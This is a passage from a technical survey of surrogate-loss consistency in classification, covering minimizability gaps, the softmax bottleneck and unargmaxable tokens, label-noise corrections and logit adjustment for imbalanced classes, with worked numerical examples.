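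The distribution has abrupt jumps in density. If the density instead changes smoothly with direction, Ji and colleagues show that the logistic minimiser has an error proportional to OPT for bounded inputs, with an extra factor of log(1/OPT) for unbounded inputs with light tails. Without smoothness, they get nearly the same result by adding a second training stage, which starts from the logistic solution and runs stochastic gradient descent on the loss max(−t, 0) over a restricted set of weights.

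*Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2020), the source of the first section's lower bound for convex surrogates, shows that stochastic gradient descent on a non-convex surrogate can guarantee an error of at most a constant times OPT for the whole family. According to Ji and colleagues, that method needs on the order of d/ε⁴ samples in d dimensions to come within ε of this guarantee, whereas their two-stage method needs d/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors in both cases.

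Some restrictions come from outside the learning problem, such as a requirement that a rule be fair or easy to interpret. In *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) studied two-class problems where the restriction limits which sets of inputs may be labelled +1 but leaves the scores otherwise free. They proved that the hinge losses, c·max(1 − t, 0), are the only surrogates that stay consistent under every such restriction.

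Minimising cross-entropy may not minimise zero-one error when the model cannot represent the optimal scores. Such a restriction could force the model to predict the same class at two inputs, A and B. Suppose A occurs 80% of the time and belongs to class 1 with probability 0.6, while B occurs 20% of the time and belongs to class 1 with probability 0.2. Predicting class 1 at both gives an error of 0.48, and predicting class 2 gives 0.52.

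Compared with a score of zero everywhere, predicting class 1 lowers the surrogate risk only at A, and predicting class 2 lowers it only at B. The reduction at each input is its probability times the calibration function at the gap between its two classes, which is 0.2 at A and 0.6 at B:

| Loss | Reduction from predicting class 1 | Reduction from predicting class 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | class 1 |
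| Cross-entropy | 0.8 × 0.020 = 0.016 | 0.2 × 0.193 = 0.039 | class 2 |

The reductions in hinge loss and zero-one error are both proportional to the gap. The reduction in cross-entropy grows roughly with the square of the gap, so cross-entropy gives too much weight to the rarer input with the clearer label.

If the restriction also limits the form of the scores, the hinge loss can fail too, as in the one-weight example. Kitagawa and colleagues give conditions under which it still works. Monotone rules, for example, meet these conditions. Under a monotone rule, raising any feature never changes the prediction from +1 to −1. Minimising the hinge loss over non-decreasing functions with values between −1 and 1 gives the best monotone rule in the population, and on a sample this minimisation is a linear program.

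### Noisy labels and a class that contains the best classifier

Even if H contains a Bayes classifier, minimising cross-entropy may not find it when labels are noisy, because larger scores eventually raise the loss and the scaling argument no longer applies. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* proves that for any direction θ* there is a two-class distribution where the linear rule with weights θ* is a Bayes classifier but the surrogate minimiser is nearly perpendicular to θ*. This holds for any convex margin loss, including those that pass the two-class test.

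Softmax regression, which minimises cross-entropy over linear scores, can fit weights in the wrong direction even when a linear rule is optimal. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed and the labels follow a softmax model with linear scores, except on a small set of score vectors where all classes are equally likely. Every prediction is optimal on that set, so the original linear rule is still a Bayes classifier. With three or more classes, and under a mild condition on the model, even an arbitrarily small set of this kind can change the direction of the fitted weights. With two classes and normal inputs, the direction stays correct even if the softmax formula is wrong everywhere.

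As a remedy, the paper proposes collecting m labels for each input and training on the majority vote. As m grows, the vote converges to the most probable class, so the data become nearly realizable. The trained classifier's error then approaches the Bayes error, provided that H is closed under positive scaling and contains a Bayes classifier, and that the most probable class is almost always unique.

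When the two most probable classes have similar probabilities, we need many labels per input for the more probable class to win the vote reliably. For p = (0.45, 0.37, 0.18), we need roughly 350 labels per input for class 1 to win 95% of the time.

### The minimizability gap

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, proved a bound for restricted classes that resembles the square-root bound for unrestricted scores. Let E(h) and R(h) be the zero-one error and cross-entropy of a scoring function h in H, and let E_H and R_H be the lowest values in H. Then

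E(h) − E_H ≤ √(2(R(h) − R_H + M)) − M₀₁.

M, the minimizability gap of cross-entropy, is R_H minus the average over inputs of the lowest conditional risk that members of H can reach at each input. Different members may be best at different inputs, so M measures how much higher the risk is when one member must be used for all of them. M₀₁ is the same quantity for the zero-one error. Neither gap can be negative.

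The theorem requires H to be symmetric, meaning that every class uses the same family of scoring functions, and complete, meaning that any real number is a possible score at any input. The one-weight model meets both conditions if we give each class its own weight, which changes neither the possible predictions nor the lowest risk.

At each of its two inputs, the label is certain and some weight makes the loss arbitrarily small, so the average lowest conditional risk is zero. The lowest risk with a single choice of weights is 0.656, so M = 0.656. For the exact minimiser, R(h) = R_H, and E_H and M₀₁ are both 0.2 and cancel. The bound therefore allows an error of up to √(2 × 0.656) ≈ 1.15, which is no restriction because the error cannot exceed 1. Using the exact calibration function instead of its square-root approximation lowers the limit to 0.99, while the true error is 0.8.

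For symmetric and complete classes, the bound is the unrestricted one with its terms rearranged. Such a class can produce any score vector at any single input, so the lowest conditional risk is the entropy H(p). The quantity R(h) − R_H + M therefore equals h's cross-entropy minus the minimum over all scoring functions.

If M is zero, the bound guarantees that the minimiser over H has the lowest error in H. M is zero if H contains scores equal to log pₖ + c at every input, or if the data are realizable and H is closed under scaling. It can be nonzero even if H contains a Bayes classifier.

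The minimizability gap M differs from the full excess of H over all functions when H limits the scores available even at a single input. For example, if every score must lie between −2 and 2 and there are ten classes, the loss cannot fall below log(1 + 9e^(−4)) ≈ 0.15 even when the label is certain. This lower limit applies to every member of H, and M leaves it out. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* extends the multiclass bounds to hypothesis classes with bounded scores. For binary classification, it also covers linear models and networks with one hidden layer.

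Mao and colleagues compared several losses by their gaps. They trained a 34-layer network on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). The table gives the average test accuracy over three runs.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiclass exponential | 87.4% | 57.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 92.6% | 70.9% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, exponent 0.5 | 92.0% | 69.9% |
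| Mean absolute error | 90.4% | 9.0% |

Mao and colleagues proved that an upper bound on the gap never increases from one row to the next. The constant in the consistency bound does not depend on the number of classes K for the first two losses, but it grows as K^(1/4) for generalised cross-entropy with exponent 0.5 and as K for mean absolute error. Cross-entropy is the best compromise between a small gap and a small constant, which agrees with the accuracies. This comparison is only suggestive, because it uses upper bounds on the gaps and not the gaps themselves. Mao and colleagues also found mean absolute error hard to optimise, which could explain why its accuracy collapsed on CIFAR-100.

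The one-weight example separates these two effects. Mean absolute error approaches its lowest value of 0.2 as w grows, so its gap is 0.2 and the corresponding bound on the error is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The best weights for this loss give the right prediction. But the slope at w = 0 is positive, so gradient descent starting there moves towards a local minimum at w ≈ −0.21, where the error is 80%.

### What these results assume about neural networks

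Mao and colleagues describe the hypothesis sets in common use as symmetric and complete. A network with unrestricted weights and intercepts in its last layer qualifies because it can produce any score vector at any one input. This holds even if the last layer's input has fewer dimensions than there are classes, although such a network cannot produce every combination of scores across inputs. M accounts for all the limits on what the network can do at several inputs at once. It depends on the true class probabilities and the lowest risk the network can reach, which are both usually unknown for a deep network.

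Recent work has improved the form of the bounds without removing the minimizability gap. Mohri and Zhong's two-class bound for their linear-core loss has no square root, but it still requires a complete class and contains the gap. When the gap is large, a linear bound can be as uninformative as a square-root one.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) proves a bound for preference learning, where a model learns to rank possible outputs from pairwise comparisons. It assumes that, for some fixed γ > 0, every scoring function in H keeps the scores of any two outputs at least γ apart at every input. A continuous network whose inputs are all the vectors of some space can satisfy this only by ranking the outputs in the same order at every input, because the difference between two scores cannot change sign without passing through zero. Text inputs are discrete, which avoids this problem, but ordinary training does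 not enforce the separation.

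## When there are fewer output dimensions than classes

Softmax cross-entropy uses K scores for K classes, but only the differences between scores matter, so K − 1 numbers are enough. A model with fewer than K − 1 outputs must give the same output for some pairs of probability vectors whose most probable classes differ, so no decision rule can be right for both.

### The fewest outputs that can work

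Ramaswamy and Agarwal define the convex calibration dimension of a target loss as the smallest number d for which some convex surrogate with d real outputs is calibrated for that target. The decision rule can be any function of the outputs, not only the argmax. For K labels, the dimension is never above K − 1, whatever the target. As with output codes, K − 1 outputs trained with squared error are enough to recover every class probability, and the rule can work out the best prediction from those. Some targets need far fewer outputs:

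| Target loss | Number of labels | Fewest outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one error | K | K − 1 |
| Distance between ordered classes | K | 1 |
| Zero-one error with abstention at cost ½ | K | at most of order log K |
| Number of wrong bits in an r-bit string | 2^r | at most r |

When classes are ordered, as with star ratings, error can be measured by the distance between the predicted and true classes. One output u with the loss |u − y| is enough to minimise the expected distance, because the minimiser is the median label. For p = (0.45, 0.37, 0.18), the median is class 2, whose expected distance from the true class is 0.63, compared with 0.73 for class 1. But class 1 is the most probable class, so predicting class 2 does not minimise zero-one error. No decision rule based on u can fix this, because u = 2 is also the minimiser for (0.37, 0.45, 0.18), where class 2 is the most probable class.

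The lower bound for zero-one error generalises this example. Take any convex surrogate with d outputs, and let all K classes have probability 1/K.

1. Suppose the conditional risk has a minimiser u, and let g_y be the gradient of the loss for label y at u. Each g_y has d entries. At a minimum, the gradients weighted by the class probabilities sum to zero.
2. Because the surrogate is convex, u also minimises the risk for every other probability vector q with Σ q_y g_y = 0. This condition is d linear equations, and probability vectors have K − 1 degrees of freedom. If d is below K − 1, a whole line of solutions passes through the uniform vector.
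3. Move a little way along this line in each direction. For one class to be most probable on both sides, its probability would have to rise at least as much as every other class's in one direction and fall no more than any other class's in the opposite direction. All the changes would then be equal, and since they sum to zero, nothing would change.
4. So the best class differs between the two sides, while the surrogate's minimiser is the same. Any decision rule is wrong on at least one side.

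Consistency for zero-one error therefore needs at least K − 1 outputs. The full proof replaces the gradients with approximate subgradients to cover losses that have corners or no minimiser. Step 2 depends on convexity, so the bound does not apply to non-convex surrogates.

### Placing classes at the corners of a polytope

The argument uses probability vectors in which all the classes are nearly tied. In *Trading Off Consistency and Dimensionality of Convex Surrogates for the Mode*, Nueve, Kimpara and colleagues (2024) asked which guarantees still hold for a surrogate with fewer outputs when such near-ties do not occur. They place each class y at a corner v_y of a polytope (a solid with flat faces) in d dimensions. The loss is the squared distance ‖u − v_y‖² between the model's output u and the correct class's corner, so the minimiser is the average of the corners weighted by the class probabilities,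 Σ p_y v_y. The model predicts the class whose corner is nearest to u.

Binary encoding is a common case. Three outputs can represent eight classes as the corners of a cube, with coordinates of 1 or −1. Suppose three of the classes have the probabilities of the running example and the other five never occur:

| Class | Corner | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, −1) | 0.45 |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1) | 0.37 |
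| 3 | (−1, 1, 1) | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | (0.64, 0.26, 0.10) | |

The corner nearest the average is (1, 1, 1), which belongs to a class with probability zero, so the prediction is always wrong, although the best possible error is 0.55.

Nueve and colleagues call predicting a class with zero probability a hallucination. They prove that for every polytope with d < K − 1 dimensions, some distribution produces one. Leaving out one corner at a time gives K convex hulls. Any d + 1 of these hulls share a corner, because K is larger than d + 1. By Helly's theorem, convex sets in d dimensions have a common point if every d + 1 of them do, so all K hulls share a point. That point is nearest to the corner of some class y, but it is also a weighted average of the other corners, so some distribution with p_y = 0 leads to the prediction y.

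The guarantee returns if one class is probable enough. On the cube, if a class has probability above one half, each coordinate of the average has the same sign as that class's corner, because the other classes together cannot outweigh it. The nearest corner is therefore the right one. This explains why K classes can need as few as log₂ K outputs under a majority condition. It is also consistent with abstention requiring few outputs, since a classifier that can abstain for a loss of ½ only has to name a class that has a majority.

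For a general polytope, if the most probable class has probability at least 1 − α, the average lies in a copy of the polytope shrunk by the factor α towards that class's corner. Nueve and colleagues prove that the surrogate is consistent on these distributions if the K shrunken copies do not overlap and the model predicts the class whose copy is nearest. Every polytope has some positive α for which the copies do not overlap.

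The permutahedron packs in many more classes. Its corners are all the orderings of d evenly spaced numbers, so d outputs can represent d! classes, each of which is a ranking of d items. If the true top ranking puts item i one place above item j, another ranking can put i at most d − 1 places below j. The average therefore keeps i above j by at least (1 − α) − α(d − 1) = 1 − αd places, which is positive when α < 1/d. With ten outputs, the constructions compare as follows:

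| Placement | Number of classes | Probability of the top class that guarantees a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Regular simplex | 11 | any |
| Cube | 1,024 | above 0.5 |
| Permutahedron | 3,628,800 | above 0.9 |

Nueve and colleagues also recover the most probable class for every distribution by training several small models. Each model places K classes in pairs at opposite ends of K/2 axes. Each coordinate of its minimiser is then the difference between two class probabilities, and the sign shows which class is more probable. K − 1 models, with pairings arranged like the rounds of a round-robin tournament, compare every pair of classes, and the most probable class wins all its comparisons. The models can train in parallel, but together they have K(K − 1)/2 outputs. Using the sizes of the differences as well as their signs reduces this number. Two models whose pairings link all the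 classes into a single ring determine every probability with K outputs in total, one more than the minimum.

### Output layers with few features

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. The last layer usually computes the score of token k as wₖ·h, where h is a vector of D features that depends on the input and wₖ is a weight vector that is the same for every input. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) gives typical sizes of about 30,000 tokens and 1,024 features for a translation model. Researchers call this mismatch between D and the vocabulary size the softmax bottleneck.

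The derivative of the conditional cross-entropy with respect to the features is Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ)wₖ. At the minimum it is zero, so

Σₖ qₖwₖ = Σₖ pₖwₖ.

The best features therefore depend on p only through the average weight vector, just as the polytope surrogate depends only on the average corner. For fixed weights, cross-entropy is a convex function of the D features, so the lower bound applies. If D is below K − 1, the best features lead to the wrong class for some probability vectors.

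Training can also adapt the weights to the probabilities that occur in the data, but all inputs share the same weights. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) restates a condition from Yang and colleagues (2018) for matching the true probabilities exactly. If all the probabilities are positive, the model can match them only if the matrix of their logarithms, with one row per context and one column per token, has rank at most D + 1.

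A small example shows how the layer can fail. Take two features, no bias terms, and four classes with the weights

- w₁ = (1, 0),
- w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2),
- w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2), and
- w₄ = (0, 0).

The first three weight vectors sum to zero, so the scores of classes 1, 2 and 3 also sum to zero for any features. The highest of these three scores is therefore at least zero. Class 4 always scores zero, so it can tie for the highest score but never exceed all the others.

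Now let p = (0.22, 0.19, 0.19, 0.40), and let the features take any value. The average weight vector under p is (0.03, 0), and cross-entropy is lowest at features of about (0.079, 0). The softmax probabilities there are about (0.270, 0.240, 0.240, 0.250), so the model predicts class 1 and has a zero-one error of 0.78, while predicting class 4 would give 0.60.

A bias term, a constant added to one class's score at every input, fixes this case. With a bias of about 0.70 for class 4, the layer can match p exactly. It then predicts class 4 whenever the features lie in a triangle around the origin. But the bias is the same for every input, so it cannot be right for every p.

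### Classes that can never win

Grivas and colleagues call a class like the fourth one unargmaxable. Without bias terms, a class is unargmaxable if its weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the other weight vectors. They credit this condition to Demeter and colleagues (2020). The weight vector is then a weighted average of the others, so the class's score is the same average of their scores and cannot exceed the largest of them. With bias terms, a class inside the hull can still have the highest score if its bias is large enough.

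Grivas and colleagues test a class exactly by looking for a feature vector that gives it a higher score than every other class. Each other class adds one linear inequality, so the search is a linear program. It finds the largest ball that fits inside the region where the class scores highest, with each feature limited to between −100 and 100. If the program has no solution, the class is unargmaxable.

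The linear program was slow for more than about a thousand classes, so they first ran a quick search. For each class, the search starts with that class's weight vector as the features. If another class wins there, the search reflects the features across the boundary between the two classes and tries again, for up to 2,500 steps. If the search succeeds, the class can win. The search can miss classes that are able to win, so the linear program checks the ones that remain.

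They applied the method to 150 public models:

| Models | Tested | With unargmaxable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, including BERT and GPT-2 | 7 | 0 |
| Translation, Helsinki | 32 | 13 |
| Translation, Edinburgh | 82 | 0 |
| Translation, Bergamot | 25 | 0 |
| Translation, FAIR | 4 | 0 |

The affected models had 427 different unargmaxable tokens between them. Only two were word stems, both rare fragments that the model could replace with other tokens. The rest were mostly noise, such as odd sequences of accented characters. For the language models, the quick search took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average.

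These counts date from 2022 and include none of today's large language models. If weights are random, unargmaxable classes should become rarer as layers widen. With 10,000 classes and weights drawn uniformly at random, Grivas and colleagues expected none above about 30 features. Trained weights are not random, though, and the affected Helsinki models had such classes with 512 features.

### Why being able to win is not enough

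Even if every class can be predicted, minimising cross-entropy may give features that predict the wrong one. Suppose the four weight vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), none of which lies in the convex hull of the others, and the class probabilities are p = (0.45, 0.37, 0.18, 0). The weight vectors of classes 1 and 2 point in opposite directions and nearly cancel, so the average weight vector under p is (0.08, 0.18). The minimising features are about (0.17, 0.37), with softmax probabilities of (0.28, 0.20, 0.35, 0.17). The prediction is therefore class 3, which is wrong 82% of the time.

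The features (0.71, 0) would rank class 1 first and give it the correct probability, 0.45. But their conditional risk is 1.453, above the minimum of 1.347, because they give class 2 too little probability. If classes 1 and 4 are opposite each other instead, the average becomes (0.45, 0.19) and class 1 scores highest, so the predicted class depends on how the weights are arranged.

The example shows that consistency does not follow from a theorem of Godey and Artzi. They prove that two-dimensional features are enough to give the most probable token its correct probability, to any accuracy, for any vocabulary size. One can place the weight vectors around a circle, point the feature vector towards the most probable token's weight vector and adjust its length. The theorem shows that suitable features exist, but consistency also requires that minimising the loss leads to them.

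When a token distribution is concentrated on a few likely tokens, minimising cross-entropy comes closer to minimising zero-one error. Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a random output matrix allows accurate probabilities for the m most likely tokens, for fairly large m, and their experiments on random and trained matrices support this. If some features give exactly the right top m probabilities, their excess cross-entropy is the total probability of the remaining tokens times the divergence within that remainder, and the features that minimise cross-entropy have at most this excess. With 1% of the probability in the remainder and a divergence of 1 nat within it, the excess is at most 0.01 nats, and the square-root bound limits the extra zero-one error to 0.14.

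*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the bottleneck as a partial limit on what models can express in practice, but a direct measurement suggests that it is not the main limit. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) compared the Pythia language models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, with the token frequencies in their training data. For about 84,000 contexts, Izzo also fitted features and output weights directly to these frequencies, limited only to 2,560 features per context. This fit was far closer to the frequencies than even the largest trained model was. However, training involved about 300 billion predictions, and Izzo leaves open whether such a good fit exists for many more contexts.

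The narrow layer also affects how fast a model learns. The gradient that reaches the features is Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ)wₖ, so any part of the error q − p that cancels in this sum doesn't affect the rest of the network. Godey and Artzi measured this cancelled part in five families of language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and found that it made up 95–99% of the norm of the gradient with respect to the scores.

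In one experiment, eight models of about 2 billion parameters differed only in the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss with about a sixteenth of the training data. In another experiment, a network with 576 features was trained on sequences that repeat a single symbol. Two features are enough to represent this task for a vocabulary of any size, but with the largest vocabularies, of up to 131,072 symbols, the network did not converge properly at any learning rate tried.

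## When weights, label noise or a different goal change the best class

Minimising softmax cross-entropy recovers the most probable class under the label distribution used in training. That distribution can differ from the true one because some labels are wrong or because the training method changes or reweights them. The goal can also be something other than zero-one error, in which case the most probable class may not be the best choice.

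Suppose the training labels at some input have probabilities p̃, and the loss for label k has weight wₖ. The conditional risk is −Σₖ wₖp̃ₖ log qₖ. Up to a constant factor, this is the cross-entropy for the rescaled probabilities, so the minimiser is

qₖ = wₖp̃ₖ / Σⱼ wⱼp̃ⱼ.

The table applies this formula to an input with true class probabilities (0.45, 0.37, 0.18).

| Change in training | Probabilities that softmax recovers | Prediction | Error on true labels |
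|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.45, 0.37, 0.18) | class 1 | 0.55 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | (0.438, 0.366, 0.195) | class 1 | 0.55 |
| Uniform label noise, 40% | (0.380, 0.348, 0.272) | class 1 | 0.55 |
| Uniform label noise, 80% | (0.310, 0.326, 0.364) | class 3 | 0.82 |
| One in five class 1 labels recorded as class 2 | (0.36, 0.46, 0.18) | class 2 | 0.63 |
| Class weights (1, 1, 3) | (0.33, 0.27, 0.40) | class 3 | 0.82 |

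### Label smoothing and uniform noise

Label smoothing replaces the one-hot label with a mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to the recorded class and spreads ε evenly over all K classes. Minimising cross-entropy then gives class k the probability (1 − ε)pₖ + ε/K. This increases with pₖ for any ε below 1, so the order of the classes stays the same. Subtracting ε/K and dividing by 1 − ε recovers the true probabilities.

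Under uniform label noise, each label changes with probability η to one of the other K − 1 classes, all equally likely. The probability of recording class k is

p̃ₖ = η/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) pₖ.

The coefficient of pₖ is positive exactly when the noise rate η is below (K − 1)/K, which is two thirds for three classes. Above that rate, the order of the classes reverses, and the least probable class becomes the most common noisy label. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes this noise as a mixture of the true label distribution and a uniform one. Smoothing the labels by ε therefore has the same effect on the population loss as noise at rate ε(K − 1)/K.

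Novello and Tonello proved in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) that cross-entropy keeps the right prediction below this noise rate. Several earlier papers had said that it does not, based on a misreading of a theorem in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The theorem shows that a loss tolerates uniform noise if its values over the K labels always add up to the same constant, as those of mean absolute error do. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

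The guarantee for losses that meet the constant-sum condition is stronger than the one for cross-entropy. For a constant-sum loss, noise only rescales the risk of every scoring function and adds a constant, so the minimiser stays the same within any hypothesis class. For cross-entropy, noise changes the minimising probabilities and preserves only their order, so the guarantee requires a model that can represent the noisy probabilities. Novello and Tonello state their theorem for any network architecture, which is too strong. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) cites a result that even mild uniform noise can leave a linear model close to random guessing.

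Label noise also lowers the excess cross-entropy of a wrong prediction. At a noise rate of 40%, the gap between the probabilities of classes 1 and 2 shrinks from 0.08 to 0.032, and the minimum excess cross-entropy of scores that favour class 2 falls from 0.0039 to 0.0007 nats.

### Noise that depends on the class

Annotators often confuse particular classes, such as two similar breeds of dog. Suppose they record class 1 as class 2 one time in five and make no other mistakes. Label 2 then has probability 0.37 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.46, and the classifier that minimises cross-entropy predicts class 2. This happens at any confusion rate above about 9%. A validation set with the same noise would not expose the problem, because the error on the recorded labels is 0.54 for class 2 and 0.64 for class 1.

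A noise matrix T describes such mistakes. Its entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability of recording label j when the true class is i, so p̃ⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢTᵢⱼ. In this example the first row is (0.8, 0.2, 0), and the other rows have a 1 on the diagonal. Theoretical work often assumes that the diagonal entry is the largest in each row. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this guarantees the correct top class only where the true label is certain, since p̃ is then a single row of T. The running example satisfies the assumption, but the top class under p̃ is still wrong.

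If T is known and invertible, Patrini and colleagues offer two corrections.

- **Forward correction** applies the noise to the model's probabilities. The loss for a recorded label j is −log Σᵢ Tᵢⱼqᵢ. At the minimum, Σᵢ qᵢTᵢⱼ equals p̃ⱼ for every j, and because T is invertible the only solution is q = p. In the example, 0.8q₁ = 0.36 gives q₁ = 0.45, and then 0.2q₁ + q₂ = 0.46 gives q₂ = 0.37.
- **Backward correction** multiplies the vector of losses by the inverse of T. In the example, a recorded label 1 gets the loss 1.25ℓ₁ − 0.25ℓ₂, where ℓₖ is the ordinary loss for label k, and the other two losses do not change. Averaged over the recorded labels, the total is 0.45ℓ₁ + 0.37ℓ₂ + 0.18ℓ₃, the true conditional risk.

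Backward correction restores the true risk for all scores, so it works with any hypothesis class. Forward correction restores only the minimiser, and only if the model is flexible enough. But the negative coefficient in backward correction makes the loss on an example with recorded label 1 fall without limit as q₂ approaches zero. Forward correction worked better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments.

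Novello and Tonello correct the predictions after training instead. Their method applies when a label switches to class k with the same probability eₖ from every other class. Then p̃ₖ = (1 − Σⱼ eⱼ)pₖ + eₖ, and subtracting eₖ from p̃ₖ restores the original order of the classes. On a two-class breast cancer data set with flip rates of 10% and 30%, the correction raised accuracy from 92.1% to 95.6%, compared with 98.2% for training on clean labels.

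The matrix T is usually unknown. If an input certainly belongs to class i, its noisy label probabilities equal row i of T. Patrini and colleagues therefore estimate each row from inputs that a network trained on the noisy labels assigns to that class with high confidence. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) also uses only noisy samples, and assumes that examples of class i receive label i more often than examples of any other class do.

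Even with the exact matrix, forward correction does not protect a network from label noise if it memorises its training labels. If each input has one recorded label j, the forward-corrected loss is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the class i with the largest Tᵢⱼ. In the running example that class is always j, so the corrected network memorises the same labels as the uncorrected one. Feng and colleagues gave networks the true matrix and found that accuracy peaked early, then fell to the level of uncorrected training. On CIFAR-10 with 80% uniform noise, they report 62.9% accuracy for plain cross-entropy and 63.3% for forward correction. Training only a linear classifier on a pretrained network, with forward correction and blended pairs of examples, reached 85.6%.

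### Class weights and balanced error

Weights of (1, 1, 3) add log 3 ≈ 1.10 to the minimising score of class 3, changing the scores from (−0.80, −0.99, −1.71) to (−0.80, −0.99, −0.62). If the goal is to minimise zero-one error, the weights are a mistake, and subtracting log wₖ from each score at prediction time removes their effect. The weights are correct if missing class 3 is three times as bad as missing either other class, as in the earlier example with unequal costs.

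Practitioners mostly use weights when some classes are rare. If 99% of examples belong to one of two classes, always predicting that class gives a zero-one error of 1%. The balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two classes, is 50%. Let πₖ be the overall frequency of class k. An error on class k adds to the balanced error in proportion to 1/πₖ, so the best prediction is the class with the highest pₖ/πₖ.

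Suppose class 3 is a third as common as each of the other classes, so that the class frequencies are (3/7, 3/7, 1/7). In the running example, pₖ/πₖ is then (1.05, 0.86, 1.26), so class 3 is the best prediction for balanced error, while class 1 is still the best for zero-one error.

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, study three ways to target the balanced error:

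1. Weight the loss for class k by 1/πₖ.
2. Train with ordinary cross-entropy, then subtract log πₖ from each score before taking the argmax.
3. Add log πₖ to each score inside the softmax during training, then predict with the unadjusted scores.

In the population, all three lead to the scores log(pₖ/πₖ) + c, or about (0.05, −0.15, 0.23) for c = 0. Menon and colleagues prove more generally that, for any positive numbers δₖ, adding log δₖ to each score sₖ inside the softmax and weighting the loss on class k by δₖ/πₖ leads to the same scores sₖ. At the minimum, e^(sₖ)δₖ is proportional to pₖδₖ/πₖ, and δₖ cancels. Setting δₖ = 1 gives the weighted loss, and δₖ = πₖ gives the adjusted one. Adjusting the scores both during and after training would divide by πₖ twice.

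The same idea applies when class frequencies change between training and use. To minimise zero-one error on data with the new frequencies, one can subtract the logarithm of each class's old frequency from its logit and add the logarithm of its new frequency. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses that adjustment after training is unbiased only if the softmax probabilities match the training distribution. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) adds that the inputs within each class must have the same distribution in training and in use.

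The three methods behave differently in practice. A network that fits every training example perfectly has zero loss whatever the weights, so weighting may change little. A fixed offset also stops mattering in the limit of very large scores, so any advantage of logit adjustment must come from training that stops before that limit. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, Menon and colleagues measured a balanced error of 53.1% for ordinary cross-entropy, 49.7% with adjustment after training and 48.9% with adjustment in the loss.

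### Generalised versions of both methods

Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, extend logit adjustment and class weighting to the generalised cross-entropy losses (1 − q_y^r)/r. Minimising these losses gives probabilities proportional to pₖ^(1/(1−r)) instead of pₖ, so the offset that targets balanced error is (log πₖ)/(1 − r). They prove that the resulting logit-adjusted loss is consistent for balanced error when 0 ≤ r < 1, where r = 0 means cross-entropy.

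They also prove that multiplying the offset by a constant τ other than 1 makes ordinary logit adjustment inconsistent. The minimiser then picks the class with the highest pₖ/πₖ^τ, which is class 1 in the running example when τ = ½. Tuning τ can still help a network whose probabilities are inaccurate. In Menon and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, using the best τ after training lowered balanced error from 22.6% to 19.1%.

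The generalised class-aware loss multiplies the generalised cross-entropy by 1/π_y and divides the scores by a margin parameter ρ_y that depends on the true class y. It reduces to ordinary weighted cross-entropy when every ρ is 1 and the generalised cross-entropy's parameter r is 0. If errors on class k are weighted by 1/πₖ, the excess weighted error is at most √(2Δ/π_min) for the weighted loss and √(2Δ)/π_min for the logit-adjusted loss, where Δ is the excess surrogate risk and π_min is the frequency of the rarest class. With π_min = 0.01, these bounds multiply √(2Δ) by 10 and 100 respectively, but Δ is measured with a different loss in each, and the 1/πₖ weights make it larger for the weighted loss. The class-aware bound also covers models with bounded scores, while the logit-adjusted bound requires a model that can produce any scores.

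These class-aware guarantees assume that every ρₖ equals 1, but the experiments set each ρₖ near the cube root of the number of examples in class k. Unequal values break consistency even with two classes, because the slope of the conditional risk at equal scores then depends on which class has the higher pₖ/(πₖρₖ), not the higher pₖ/πₖ. If one class is 100 times as common as the other, the rare class can get the higher score even when its pₖ/πₖ is less than a quarter of the common class's.

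Cortes and colleagues trained 32-layer networks on image datasets whose class sizes fell exponentially. The table gives their balanced errors, divided by the number of classes. The ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, ratio 100 | CIFAR-10, ratio 1,000 | CIFAR-100, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.2% | 24.6% | 61.5% |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 28.0% | 25.2% | 62.2% |
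| Logit-adjusted, τ = 1 | 22.3% | 21.8% | 56.2% |
| Generalised class-aware | 21.9% | 20.2% | 54.0% |
| Generalised logit-adjusted | 20.7% | 20.4% | 53.7% |

Weighting alone did slightly worse than no correction, although it is consistent. At an imbalance ratio of 1,000, the results of the two new losses were too close to tell apart, since each had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. The test sets had the same imbalance as the training sets, so the rarest CIFAR-10 class had about one test image at that ratio.

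### Unequal costs and fairness

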